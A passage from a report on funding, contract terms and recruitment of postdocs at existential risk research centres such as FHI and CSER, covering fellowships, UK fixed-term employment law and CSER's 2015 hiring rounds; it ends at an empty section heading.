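Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at FHI, concluded when the institute closed that long-term funding with few limits on research topics is more valuable than a large sum, because new subjects take time to become respectable. Applicants for project grants have to describe their research in advance to people who may never have heard of the problem. FHI did some of its most influential work on topics that had no established literature.

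At the direct costs worked out above, £807,000 would employ five postdocs for three years or three postdocs for five years. Hiring five would cover more subjects and give more people a start in the field, but three people on longer posts could finish slower projects and would not have to look for their next job in the second year. The longer posts seem better for a field with few senior researchers, because people who stay for five years are more likely to become able to supervise others.

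Sandberg's conclusion has limits. Loosely restricted money removes one of the few outside checks on a centre's work, and a donor may not discover for years that little has come of it. Money of any kind also cannot help if the university will not let the centre hire, which is why much of FHI's largest gift went unspent.

Some gifts fall between core and project funding because they pay for a particular person. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and funds research on them, announced $1 million for CSER in *University of Cambridge* (2023). Its support over the previous year had paid for a five-year post for the centre's new director, Matthew Connelly, who was to start in July 2023. The institute wrote that CSER could not have recruited a director without this money. Such a gift can help postdocs more than funding one extra research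 post would, because a director can raise money for several.

Centres cannot simply apply for this kind of support. The Future of Life Institute accepts proposals only when it opens a competition. A new centre without donor contacts will probably have to start with project grants, even if core funding would suit it better.

### Personal fellowships

Researchers on personal fellowships choose their own research, but winning a fellowship takes a good idea, a willing host and usually many months. The host also doesn't get anyone to work on its existing projects.

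The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, funds three-year postdoctoral fellowships. *Postdoctoral Fellow, British Academy*, a listing for CSER with a September 2025 deadline, called for research proposals that fitted the centre's mission and would lead to a significant publication. A mentor would help the fellow settle into the department. The listing also mentioned improving the fellow's chances of a permanent university post, an aim that most project posts state less explicitly, but it did not promise a job at Cambridge afterwards.

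The British Academy scheme suits philosophers, historians and political scientists, but not people who want to build climate models or test AI systems. Cambridge classes the Academy with the research councils as a funder that pays 80 per cent of the full cost. A British Academy fellow therefore costs the university much less than a postdoc on the same salary whose charity grant excludes overheads.

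The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship is narrower, paying for research on how advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe or for technical work that could reduce that risk. Work on making AI systems generally more capable, or on preventing collisions between driverless cars, does not qualify by itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, the fellowship pays $80,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, plus a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing.

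Applicants can come from any country and choose a host anywhere, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*. They must first find a mentor at the host, typically a professor, who agrees in writing to support their research. The mentor also promises to find the fellow office space and a place in the local research community, according to *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*. This makes applying hard for someone who knows nobody in the field, but it should also keep fellows from arriving to find that no one has time to talk to them.

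The funding lasts up to three years, but the institute decides each year whether to renew it, according to Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. A fellow should therefore ask whether the university will offer a three-year contract or a series of one-year contracts.

At $1.30 to the pound, $80,000 is about £61,500, which would cover the salary and employer's contributions in the Cambridge example if the institute allowed the university to use it for both. But the institute lists no payment towards overheads, so a host like Cambridge would still have to absorb most of the £87,339 a year. A mentor's enthusiasm may not persuade a department to agree to that.

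The fellowship requires fellows to confirm that they know the institute considers moving to certain AI companies "a net negative for humanity", even to join a safety team. These are companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities while not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who takes a job at one of them within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay, including any bonus or stock options, to a charity that both the fellow and the institute accept. The published promise sets no end date for the donations.

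The institute wants researchers who have no financial interest in the companies they study. This is reasonable, since a postdoc who hopes to join a company may hesitate to criticise it. But the condition also penalises someone who concludes that safety work inside a company does more good, and it rules out some of the best-paid jobs in AI safety just as the fellowship ends. Candidates who already oppose working in industry give up nothing by agreeing to it, but those who are undecided should probably look for other funding first.

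The institute names only four postdoctoral fellows, one from 2022, one from 2023 and two from 2024. It closed the most recent round in January 2026 and then announced that it would take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme. It has given no date for reopening, so a researcher finishing a doctorate in 2027 cannot plan on this fellowship.

### Who is paying in late 2026

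With the Buterin fellowship paused, a postdoc seeking a university post in this field is more likely to find one funded by a project grant. CSER's two research posts of 2026 rely on the Economic and Social Research Council, which supports social science in general, and the Grantham Foundation, which supports environmental work. Neither funder exists to study existential risk, and both posts came about because someone at CSER found an overlap between the centre's interests and the funder's.

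Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has for years been the largest private donor to AI safety. It has funded universities as well as nonprofits. Professors can use its grants to hire postdocs, and their universities may advertise the jobs as ordinary posts in computer science or public policy. Candidates who follow only the donor's announcements could miss them.

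Public AI safety institutes can pay for academic posts in the same indirect way. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund open to university teams for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Epidemiologists and historians of nuclear weapons can make little use of this money, and no public institute of comparable size covers existential risk in general.

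The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed how suddenly a large donor can disappear. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had started that February and promised more than $100 million within months, much of it for work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's future. When the exchange failed, the fund's staff resigned. Some recipients never got the money they expected, and the bankrupt company demanded that others return what they had received.

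It is unclear how many academic postdocs lost posts. Nonprofits and people living on individual grants probably suffered more at first, because a university that has signed an employment contract must keep paying the salary even if the donor fails, at least until it lawfully ends the contract. Posts that universities had planned but not yet filled had no such protection. The collapse also left many applicants competing for the remaining donors' money, which would have made new posts harder to fund even at centres that had never dealt with FTX.

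A centre can reduce this danger by taking money from several funders, with grants that end in different years. CSER's two posts already end ten months apart. A candidate can ask who the funder is, whether the university has received the money or only a promise of it, and who will pay the salary if the funder withdraws.

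## Setting the length, pay and rank of a fixed-term post

A centre with money for a postdoc has to decide how long the contract will last, what rank to offer, who will choose the research and whether applicants need a doctorate. The grant's end date usually limits the length, and the university's pay scale determines the salary for each rank. The centre has more freedom over the other terms, and a poor choice can put off good candidates or leave the person hired too little time to finish anything.

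In 2019, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) invited applications at two ranks for a post turning its research into policy proposals, advertised as *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate in Public Policy for Global Risk (Fixed Term)*. Its posts on AI and biosecurity in 2025 and on environmental risk in 2026 were for research associates only. FHI preferred contracts of two or three years, as Sandberg explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). For comparison, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy hires postdocs to study technology and society, mostly on subjects other than catastrophic risk.

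| Post | Length | Rank and annual pay | Who chooses the research | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER, public policy, 2019 | To 30 November 2022 "in the first instance" | Research associate or senior research associate | Mainly the centre | Doctorate or comparable professional experience |
| CSER, AI and biosecurity, 2025 | 12 months | Research associate, £37,174 to £45,413 | Postdoc answers questions developed with senior colleagues | Doctorate |
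| CSER, environmental risk, 2026 | To 30 September 2028 | Research associate, £37,694 to £46,049 | Mainly the postdoc | Doctorate |
| FHI, 2005–2024 | Two or three years, renewable | Various ranks | Often the researcher | Usually a conventional academic record |
| CITP, for September 2027 | 12 months, renewable for a second year | Postdoctoral research associate or higher | Usually the postdoc with a faculty adviser | Recent or nearly complete doctorate |

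### Pay, rank and independence

The pay bands for CSER's 2025 and 2026 posts differ by only 1.4 per cent, which looks like an ordinary annual rise on a common scale. The researcher on the 12-month contract therefore earned nothing extra for accepting less security. A centre can try to compensate for a short contract by appointing someone further up the band. The top of the 2026 band was £8,355 above the bottom, so a candidate has good reason to ask where they would start.

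Advertising at two ranks attracts a wider range of people. In a 2020 round, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told applicants who were unsure of their level to apply for both, and the panel assessed them at each (*Research Associate/Senior Research Associate*). But a centre that does this must be able to afford the senior appointment. If a senior research associate cost 30 per cent more, a grant that would pay a research associate for 36 months would run out after about 28. The senior person may still be the better choice for a centre that is short of supervisors.

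The shorter the contract, the stronger the case for assigning the research. Someone who spends four months developing a research agenda has used up a third of a 12-month post, so CSER sensibly gave the AI and biosecurity researcher a list of questions. For the environmental post, which would last about 22 months for someone who started in December 2026, the University of Cambridge asked for independent research and an agenda that went beyond the researcher's own specialism. In the 2020 round, CSER listed possible topics but encouraged applicants to propose their own. Even a short post should probably leave some time for the researcher's own ideas, because someone who has only answered other people's questions will have less to say in a later application for a fellowship or lectureship.

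CSER required a doctorate for its 2025 and 2026 posts. It was more flexible about the 2019 policy post, presumably because someone who has worked in a ministry may know more about getting a proposal adopted than someone with a new PhD. Sandberg regretted that Oxford made it impossible for FHI to hire people without a conventional academic background, and recalled that this sometimes kept it from appointing people from under-represented groups. A doctorate shows that someone can finish a long piece of research, which is useful to a centre with few supervisors, but a good record of published reports can show much the same.

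### One, two, three or five years

A centre with a three-year grant should normally offer a three-year contract. The University of Exeter's *Manager's Guidance managing fixed term contracts* tells managers to appoint someone for the longest period they expect to need them and to avoid a succession of short contracts. The University of Cambridge's policy is also to appoint researchers for the length of the project, normally up to five years at first, provided they pass probation. Three one-year contracts would give the centre two more chances to let the researcher go, but the researcher would have to look for work every year.

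A one-year post makes sense if a donor has given a modest sum to answer a specific question, as happened with the AI and biosecurity post. It may also suit someone who already has a job to go to afterwards. It is a poor way to bring newcomers into the field, because they have to learn the subject, produce something and look for their next job in the same year. CITP's optional second year helps, but it depends on performance and funding, so a cautious postdoc would still apply elsewhere during the first year.

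Two years is enough for a well-planned project, but probably not for one that needs new data or a new method. Three years leaves time to recover from a false start. Five years suits slower projects and researchers who will go on to supervise others, but it makes a bad appointment expensive, which is why FHI avoided long contracts.

### FHI's case for short contracts

Sandberg claimed that Oxford could hardly ever dismiss anyone. If so, he argued, a centre with long contracts has to be sure of every person it hires, and will tend to choose safe candidates with standard records. Short contracts limit the harm from a bad hire, so the centre can take a chance on unusual people. Sandberg estimated that "maybe about 30%" of people given a job at FHI were offered an extension, and thought the uncertainty helped to attract people who loved the work and deter those mainly interested in their careers.

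At that rate, a centre using two-year contracts would have to hire more than three people, and pay for nearly seven years of research in total, to find one it wanted to keep. The other people's salaries would still pay for useful research, and many of FHI's former junior staff went on to do well elsewhere. But the 30 per cent is a rough recollection and a poor measure of how many people were unsuitable, since good researchers who left before their contracts ended, or whose funding ran out, would also have gone without an extension. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring from 2020, and the AI governance team left to become an independent organisation in 2021.

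One reader of Sandberg's report agreed that short contracts are useful for trying out untested juniors, but objected that they exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families. Someone with a permanent post would have to give it up for two years' salary and perhaps nothing afterwards, so refusing doesn't make them a careerist. The objection is serious because the field most lacks experienced people. Short contracts also favour people with savings. In *Reducing the Precarity of Academic Research Careers*, discussed below, policymakers and researchers worried that only people from privileged backgrounds can afford years of insecure work.

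Menard surveyed 179 people who had spent at least eight years in insecure research jobs for *The systemic marginalisation of long-term casualised researchers in UK higher education*. Thirty-six per cent had never applied for a fellowship or lectureship, and caring responsibilities contributed to many of their reasons, such as being unable to move or having no time to apply. The respondents volunteered, and nearly all worked at large research universities, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that people who remain on short contracts are simply those who love the work most.

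Short contracts also give power to whoever controls renewals. At FHI the faculty ultimately controlled them, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

Sandberg's argument is strongest for junior researchers with little record to judge them by. A centre that accepts it could still give newcomers two years and offer five to an experienced person whose work it can already assess, with a serious review during probation.

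### Effects on what people study

Insecure contracts may lead researchers to choose safer topics. Science|Business' *Survey of UK researchers finds that precarious employment leads to conservative science* describes a survey of about 350 geographers in Britain. One respondent reported feeling pressure to work on fashionable issues and losing weeks of thinking and writing time to job applications. Johanne Bruun, who co-wrote the survey report, said researchers are cautious because they move towards subjects with more jobs, avoid work that might look too radical or political, and accept so many extra duties that they have little time for ambitious ideas.

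The same pressures could be worse in existential risk research, where some important questions have no established journal or literature. They might also push some people towards the field. Bruun said the few geography jobs tend to be in climate and the environment, so a geographer looking for job security might well end up studying climate catastrophe. The survey recorded what people believed about their own choices and did not compare their topics with those of permanent staff.

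*Reducing the Precarity of Academic Research Careers* (2021), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, examined the wider problem of insecure research jobs. It drew on reports from 15 countries, interviews with about 100 policymakers, funders, employers and researchers, and a 2018 survey of scientific authors. In the survey, 75 per cent of those aged up to 34 and 51 per cent of those aged 35 to 44 had fixed-term contracts. People in several countries told the OECD that their best graduates no longer wanted research careers. Carthage Smith, an analyst who worked on the report, repeated this to Times Higher Education, though it was an impression from interviews, not a measurement of ability.

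However, the OECD also found that authors on fixed-term contracts received more citations and published in more prestigious journals than those on indefinite contracts, even after adjusting for age, sex and discipline. They also spent more of their time on research. Insecurity might make people work harder, but there are other explanations. People with few publications are less likely to get another contract, so they drop out of the comparison. Employers also rely more on citation counts when judging fixed-term staff, which gives these staff a reason to choose subjects that many others already study.

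Researchers can therefore have high citation counts while choosing safe projects. In a 2017 analysis cited by the OECD, Wang and colleagues used 15 years of citation data and concluded that such measures bias funding and hiring against novel work. None of this research tests whether a three-year contract leads to bolder work than a one-year one. A centre can still reduce the pressure to choose safe projects by telling a new postdoc that it will judge them on one difficult piece of work and will say so in a reference.

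### UK law on renewing contracts

A British employer can make a first fixed-term contract as long as it likes and, as the University of Oxford's *Fixed-term employee regulations* explains, needs no specific justification for the fixed term. Under Regulation 8 of *The Fixed-term Employees (Prevention of Less Favourable Treatment) Regulations 2002*, however, an employee becomes permanent if they have had at least one renewal or earlier fixed-term contract, they have worked continuously for the employer for four years, and the employer could not justify the fixed term on objective grounds when it made or last renewed the current contract.

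If a centre hires someone for three years and then renews the contract for two more without objective grounds, the end date stops applying once the employee reaches four years' service. A single five-year contract would not have this effect, because it has not been renewed. An employer and its unions can agree on different limits, or on which reasons count as objective. Loughborough University's *Ordinance XLIII*, for example, lists reasons for going beyond four years that the university has agreed with three unions.

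For grant-funded researchers, the main dispute is whether the end of a grant is a good enough reason. The University and College Union (UCU), which represents academics, argues in *Advice for research managers employing fixed-term research staff* that temporary outside funding is not enough by itself. But Oxford won on this point in February 2025 in the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Kearn Grisdale v The Chancellors, Masters and Scholars*. Grisdale, an astrophysics postdoc, had worked there since October 2017 on a series of contracts, all funded by outside grants. The latest ran from April 2022 to March 2025.

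The tribunal accepted that Oxford needed to match the contract to the grant, keep the department within its budget and stay free to change its research priorities. It declined to judge how the university organised its finances. It also reasoned that an unfunded permanent contract would inevitably end in redundancy. The decision does not bind other tribunals, and it relied on evidence that Oxford had no reasonable expectation of further funding each time it made a contract. The University of Oxford's *Contract type* warns departments that repeated renewal of funding weakens this defence. A centre whose main donor has renewed its support three times would find it harder to argue that it expected the work to stop.

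Some universities offer open-ended contracts that depend on outside funding. Oxford uses them for work that is central to a department's plans and likely to keep attracting money, but its personnel office reports that relatively few staff have one. Cambridge normally moves researchers to an open-ended contract on renewal, sometimes with a clause about how long the funding will last. However, the union's Cambridge branch found that the university had renewed some contracts on their existing terms, according to Varsity's *Two thirds of Cambridge researchers employed on ‘precarious’ temporary contracts*. More than 69 per cent of Cambridge's research staff were on fixed-term contracts, and 13 per cent had contracts of a year or less.

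Since July 2025, the University of Manchester has moved staff whose work is continuing to a "finite funded permanent contract" after three years. About 300 people were due to benefit at the start. In its *Update to the University's Policy and Procedure on Contracts of Employment*, the local union branch, UMUCU, calls these fixed-term contracts with better redundancy terms, including three extra months of employment and more time to find another job at the university. The description is fair, but three months' pay is still valuable to someone between grants.

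UCU's *Researchers Manifesto Guidance* (2025) proposes that departments or faculties employ researchers in a shared pool. If one grant ended, a researcher could stay on and move to another project. A large faculty could do this more easily than a small existential risk centre, where an expert on AI policy cannot take over a project on volcanoes.

From 1 January 2027, employees in England, Scotland and Wales will be protected against ordinary unfair dismissal after six months instead of two years, according to the government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. Letting a fixed-term contract expire counts as a dismissal, so the employer will need a fair reason even at the end of a one-year post, though the end of a grant will often be one. A researcher with two years' service may also be entitled to redundancy pay, according to an older government guide, *Fixed-term employment contracts*.

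These rules limit how far a centre can copy FHI. If it has money to continue the same work but lets a contract expire because it hopes to find someone better, it takes a legal risk. The University of Cambridge's *Ending Fixed Term Contracts* says departments must not use the end of an appointment to avoid dealing with poor performance. A centre that wants to try people out must therefore still tell them when their work is not good enough.

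### A 36-month grant, month by month

Recruitment can easily take seven months of a three-year grant. In the example below, the centre starts recruiting when the grant begins and follows roughly the same timetable as CSER did for its environmental post. CSER advertised that post from 15 June to 9 August 2026 and planned interviews for early September. The end-of-contract steps follow Cambridge's procedure, and the other dates are estimates.

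| Month | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2027 | The grant begins, and the centre writes the advertisement and gets approval to recruit |
| 2–3 | October–November 2027 | Candidates apply |
| 4 | December 2027 | The centre interviews candidates and makes an offer |
| 5–7 | January–March 2028 | The successful candidate works three months' notice and moves |
| 8 | April 2028 | The postdoc starts, with 29 months left |
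| 9–18 | May 2028–February 2029 | The postdoc concentrates on research |
| 19 | March 2029 | The postdoc has a first annual appraisal and discusses future jobs |
| 20–24 | April–August 2029 | The postdoc finishes the first papers, and the centre seeks money to extend the post |
| 25–28 | September–December 2029 | The postdoc must start applying for academic jobs that begin in September 2030 |
| 29–30 | January–February 2030 | Interviews begin, and the personnel office reminds the department of the end date |
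| 31–33 | March–May 2030 | The department consults the postdoc, gives formal notice and looks for other university posts |
| 34–36 | June–August 2030 | The postdoc finishes the project and leaves on 31 August |

The postdoc has only 17 months, from April 2028 to August 2029, before job applications start to take time from research. A centre can lengthen this period by advertising before the grant begins. For its 2019 policy post, CSER closed applications on 12 November and planned interviews for the week of 25 November, just before the Templeton project started in December. Someone hired on that schedule who had to give three months' notice could start in month 4 and have 21 months before applying elsewhere. The centre needs a firm commitment from the funder first, or it may have to withdraw an offer.

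If recruitment takes seven months, the centre will have about £31,000 left over, based on the earlier estimate of a Cambridge research associate's salary and employer contributions. It should ask the funder early whether it can spend this after the official end date. If the funder agrees, the postdoc could stay until March 2031.

### A 12-month contract, month by month

Someone on a one-year contract who wants to move directly into another academic post must start applying in the second month. CITP, for example, set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for posts starting around 1 September 2027. The timetable below assumes the same dates a year later.

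| Month | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2027 | The postdoc starts and agrees the research questions |
| 2–3 | October–November 2027 | The postdoc must start applying, and needs references and a research proposal |
| 4 | December 2027 | Applications close for some posts that start in September 2028 |
| 5 | January 2028 | The postdoc returns to research full-time |
| 6 | February 2028 | The postdoc completes six months' service, and the personnel office reminds the department of the end date |
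| 7–8 | March–April 2028 | The department tells the postdoc whether it expects to extend the contract and begins consultation |
| 9–10 | May–June 2028 | The postdoc applies for newly advertised project posts while writing up results |
| 11 | July 2028 | The postdoc attends interviews and finishes the main paper |
| 12 | August 2028 | The contract ends |

By the December deadline, the postdoc will have produced little in the new job, so their applications will depend mostly on work from their doctorate or previous post. The later project posts may not start in time. CSER advertised its AI and biosecurity post on 30 May 2025 and planned interviews for late July, which might have allowed a September start. Someone whose contract ended in August 2026 would have faced a gap before the environmental post, because its interviews were not due until September.

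Under guidance from the University of Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, the university's formal procedure starts six months before a fixed-term post ends, which is too late to help much. The guidance itself says this "does little to ensure continued employment" and tells mentors to discuss careers much earlier. It also schedules the first appraisal for the end of the first year, when a 12-month postdoc is already leaving.

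A centre that hopes to keep someone for a second year should therefore try to decide by the end of November, before the main deadlines. That is very early to judge their work, and the money may not yet be certain. If the centre cannot decide by then, it should tell the postdoc to apply elsewhere and allow time for applications in the research plan.

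## Defining a new centre's first posts and finding candidates

A new centre can advertise jobs it has already designed, or ask researchers what they would do if hired. It also has to decide how soon to employ someone to coordinate the others. CSER tried both kinds of advertisement in 2015, inviting ideas from almost any discipline in the spring and advertising four posts with set duties in the autumn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director, wrote about both rounds at the time and answered applicants' questions in public. Few centres have explained their early hiring so openly, but nearly all the evidence comes from the person responsible for it.

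### Plans made before the money arrived

In April 2014 CSER had no researchers. It had received £84,000 to get started, and a donor had promised £50,000 a year for three years. Beckstead (2014) recorded how CSER would use more funding in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*. An extra £20,000 a year, combined with the promised donation, would pay for one postdoc. With £1.5 million to £2 million, CSER would hire a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years. With about £5 million, it would hire eight or nine postdocs and add a project manager.

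Ó hÉigeartaigh expected that a director would be hard to find, and that the last four or five postdocs on the largest team would be moderately hard to find. He was less keen on starting with a single postdoc, because that would be a poor test of whether the centre could work. At FHI, where he and Beckstead both worked, a recent advertisement had attracted four people the institute wanted to hire, but FHI could pay for only one. He thought FHI would run short of good candidates if it received £2 million at short notice, but that a more systematic search would easily solve the problem.

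They were discussing how much money the two centres could use, and a centre that cannot find staff has a weak case for funding. Beckstead warned readers of a possible bias. But CSER won its grants within a year and then had to search for staff, which gave the forecast a rough test.

### The open call of spring 2015

CSER advertised up to four full-time postdoctoral posts, with a deadline of 24 April. It had three projects ready, each with senior academics attached:

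- The economist Partha Dasgupta would work with a postdoc on whether cost-benefit analysis can cope with extreme risks, and on how reducing them compares with other global priorities.
- The conservation biologist William Sutherland would supervise work on horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new dangers.
- Robert Doubleday, of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and Martin Rees wanted to know how to make scientists more alert to risk without discouraging innovation.

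Applicants did not have to choose one of these. CSER said its main criterion was how well the candidate and their proposed project suited its broad aims. Applicants had to submit a research proposal of up to 1,500 words and have a doctorate by the start date.

CSER could be this flexible because some of its money was not tied to a project. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to find people and ideas the centre had not thought of, and expected later calls to be much narrower. He said much of the biggest progress at FHI had come from cosmologists, philosophers and neuroscientists whose relevance had not been obvious to him at first.

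One prospective applicant read the job description, the website and the staff biographies and still could not tell whom CSER wanted. The job description required a doctorate in "a relevant field", but the academics attached to the projects included an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography. Most people with a science doctorate would have the skills it listed, such as scientific literacy and strong quantitative reasoning. The applicant also asked which journals would publish the work and what jobs CSER expected its postdocs to have two years later.

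The applicant's main worry was supervision. A postdoc on Dasgupta's project would work for one professor in one discipline, as postdocs usually do. But a postdoc who brought their own idea, in a subject nobody at the centre knew, might end up assisting on other people's projects or building a new line of research alone. Applicants to an older centre can judge from its past publications which is more likely, but CSER had none yet. The applicant was reluctant to write a long proposal that might only puzzle the panel.

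Huw Price, CSER's academic director, replied that postdocs would publish mainly in the journals of their home disciplines, which would also make those disciplines more aware of extreme risks. He expected most postdocs to have careers in those disciplines afterwards. This approach was realistic for such a young field, but postdocs would have to satisfy reviewers in their old discipline while learning a new subject.

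Ó hÉigeartaigh said CSER would arrange supervision case by case, with either two supervisors or a supervisor and an outside adviser. In 2014 he had helped a candidate prepare a grant proposal on geoengineering with sulphate particles, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. CSER could supervise the social and policy questions but not the climate modelling, so it arranged for a climate specialist to advise the candidate, who would spend part of the postdoc with the specialist's group in Germany. A computer scientist might split their time between CSER and a technical group in Cambridge. A lawyer working on biosecurity would need a senior lawyer to guide them and biologists to check the science. If CSER could not find suitable support, it might have to turn the person down.

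These were sensible plans, but CSER had little experience of carrying them out. The funder rejected the geoengineering proposal, so the arrangement was never tested. An outside adviser has their own students and no obligation to a centre that doesn't employ them. Before accepting such a post, a candidate could reasonably ask the adviser to confirm how often they would meet and who would read drafts.

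Ó hÉigeartaigh also offered to read outlines of a third to half a page and tell people whether a full application was worthwhile. This could save applicants a lot of work. If 100 people each spent 15 hours on a full proposal, they would spend 1,500 hours in total. If they each spent an hour on an outline first and the centre encouraged 30 to continue, the total would fall to 550 hours. The director would need about 17 hours to read the outlines at ten minutes each.

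The applicant replied that the answers had made the position sound much more attractive. But this exchange took place on a forum whose readers were already interested in existential risk. An epidemiologist who saw the position on a job board would have had the same doubts and was unlikely to see the answers. A centre that makes an open call should include these answers in the advertisement, along with the offer to read outlines.

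### Where CSER looked

Ó hÉigeartaigh used five main channels to advertise the spring posts:

- CSER's advisers, who passed the news to their own contacts
- the standard academic job boards
- emails to the top 10 to 20 departments in each of the most relevant fields
- staff at other existential risk organisations, online forums and a popular blog
- small specialist centres and individual authors outside the existential risk community, in subjects such as foresight, security and international relations

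CSER named seven disciplines in its last reminder before the deadline. If it emailed 10 to 20 departments in each, that channel alone involved 70 to 140.

Ó hÉigeartaigh approached specialist centres through chains of introductions. He asked each contact to recommend candidates and circulate the advertisement, then wrote to the people they suggested. He contacted Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, and others in the same area. They introduced him to people at the Good Judgement Project, a large study of forecasting, who introduced him to further centres. One of these was the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis in Australia, whose director he had never heard of. A very good application came from there, probably from Bonnie Wintle, since CSER hired her from that centre and she had also worked with the Good Judgement Project.

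Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the ten best candidates came about equally from the existential risk community, ordinary academic advertising and outreach to specialists. CSER hired three people, all of whom he believed were new to existential risk. Shahar Avin came from Google and had a background in philosophy of science. Yang Liu came from Columbia University and worked on mathematical logic and decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Wintle was to lead work on horizon scanning.

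This is too little evidence to justify dividing a recruitment budget into thirds. If a channel supplied three of the ten, and the ten were a random sample, its long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The hires are even weaker evidence about the community's value. If three or four of the top ten came through it, a panel picking three of the ten at random would still have had a 17 to 29 per cent chance of picking none of them. Someone who hears of a job from a friend in the community may also be new to the field.

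Ó hÉigeartaigh did not publish how many applications came from each channel or how much time each channel took. Specialist outreach might, for example, have produced three strong candidates from ten applications and weeks of correspondence, while a job board produced three from 200 applications and an hour's work. In that case the job board would have taken less of the director's time but given the panel far more applications to read. A centre can collect these figures by asking every applicant where they saw the post and recording the time spent on each channel.

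He found the search very labour-intensive, even with help from several people at other organisations, and did not expect to have time to repeat it on that scale. He hoped CSER would become well known enough that candidates would come to it. That would save time, but people who already follow a centre are likely to resemble the people already working there. Without the chain of introductions, CSER would probably have missed the Australian applicant. If time is short, it may be best spent on the specialist centres, because an established centre's reputation can partly replace the other channels.

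CSER and FHI also sent each other candidates. Each had excellent applicants who did not fit its own vacancies but might be strong contenders at the other, and Ó hÉigeartaigh planned to recommend some of his to FHI. Other organisations can easily do the same if the applicants agree, but a decade later the organisers of AI safety fellowships rarely did.

### How many good candidates there were

When asked whether the field was short of money or of people, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that jobs were still competitive. CSER had attracted many applicants, and the pool of top candidates was deep enough for this round, although it "could have been deeper". The panel had turned down people he would usually have considered excellent. But he would not rule out a shortage of talent, because one round was too little evidence and further hiring at CSER and FHI would take some of the best candidates. He suspected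 that many of the people the field most needed were finishing doctorates in relevant subjects and had no connection with it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, reported that CSER had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. In 2014 he had expected the later postdocs in a team of that size to be moderately hard to find, which fits fairly well with CSER finding them within about a year. A lack of money had held the centre back for longer than the search for candidates did. Candidates for AI posts may have been harder to find, since in 2016 CSER would recruit another postdoc on AI policy or forecasting only if it could identify a suitable person, though its existing grants were by then fully committed.

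A recruitment round for postdocs is weak evidence about the supply of senior staff. In early 2022 a CSER team advertised for a senior research associate to work on the long-term risks and governance of AI, and extended the deadline from 30 January to 27 February. A reader offered to send names but warned that most of them were probably too junior, and the team accepted the offer. One extended deadline proves little, but MATS's interviewees later described the same difficulty in finding people senior enough across AI safety.

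### The specified posts of autumn 2015

The second round, with a deadline of 12 November, was for the four posts tied to the Templeton grant, so applicants no longer proposed their own subjects. The table compares the two rounds. Its spring results are based on Ó hÉigeartaigh's descriptions of what each person would work on, because CSER did not publish a list matching hires to projects.

| Subject | Spring 2015 | Autumn 2015 |
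|---|---|---|
| Evaluating extreme risks | Offered, no apparent hire | Advertised as a set post |
| Horizon scanning | Wintle | Not advertised |
| Responsible innovation | Offered, no apparent hire | Advertised as a set post |
| Risk and the culture of science | Not offered | Advertised as a set post |
| Applicant's own idea | Avin and Liu | Not invited |
| Academic project management | Not offered | Advertised as a set post |

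Before the spring deadline, Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most of that year's hires to fit the ready-made projects, but only one of the three clearly did. CSER gained a decision theorist it had not planned for and a philosopher of science who was still choosing between projects that autumn, though it had to advertise two of its original subjects again. This would have been a serious failure if a funder had been expecting results on all three subjects, but it isn't one if the money is flexible.

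The autumn advertisements gave applicants most of the information missing in the spring. For the post on evaluating risk, CSER listed questions about future generations, tiny probabilities of enormous harm, and how to act when moral theories disagree. It named philosophy and economics as the obvious disciplines but welcomed people from others. It would also accept experience in policy, industry or a think tank in place of a doctorate. Ó hÉigeartaigh still expected to hire mainly academics while the centre built its reputation in a traditional university.

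By August 2016 Simon Beard was working on population ethics and alternatives to cost-benefit analysis, and Adrian Currie was working on the culture of science. Julius Weitzdörfer, a specialist in disaster law, probably filled the post on responsible innovation. A philosopher hired for a philosophy project is easier to supervise and to compare with other applicants. But CSER could define only posts it had already thought of, and funders had influenced those too. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre's first successful grants leaned towards philosophy and the social sciences partly because of its founders' reputations and contacts. He still wanted more expertise in AI, geoengineering, biological risk and nuclear risk.

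A centre should probably specify a post when a grant requires particular results or when only one senior person has time to supervise. An open call makes more sense when the money is flexible and several supervisors can take on a newcomer. The worst option is to advertise an open call when the posts are already specified, because dozens of people will write proposals the centre is not free to accept.

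A centre with money for three posts could specify two, leave the third open, and tell applicants which is which. CSER came close to this in its spring call, but did not say how many posts it was keeping for the ready-made projects. The narrowing that Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted did not last, since in 2020 CSER was again encouraging applicants to suggest their own topics. CSER also considered exceptional people who approached it without answering an advertisement. In 2016 it was supporting a candidate's application for a European fellowship on nuclear disarmament, which would have added a subject without using its own salary money.

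### When to hire a coordinator

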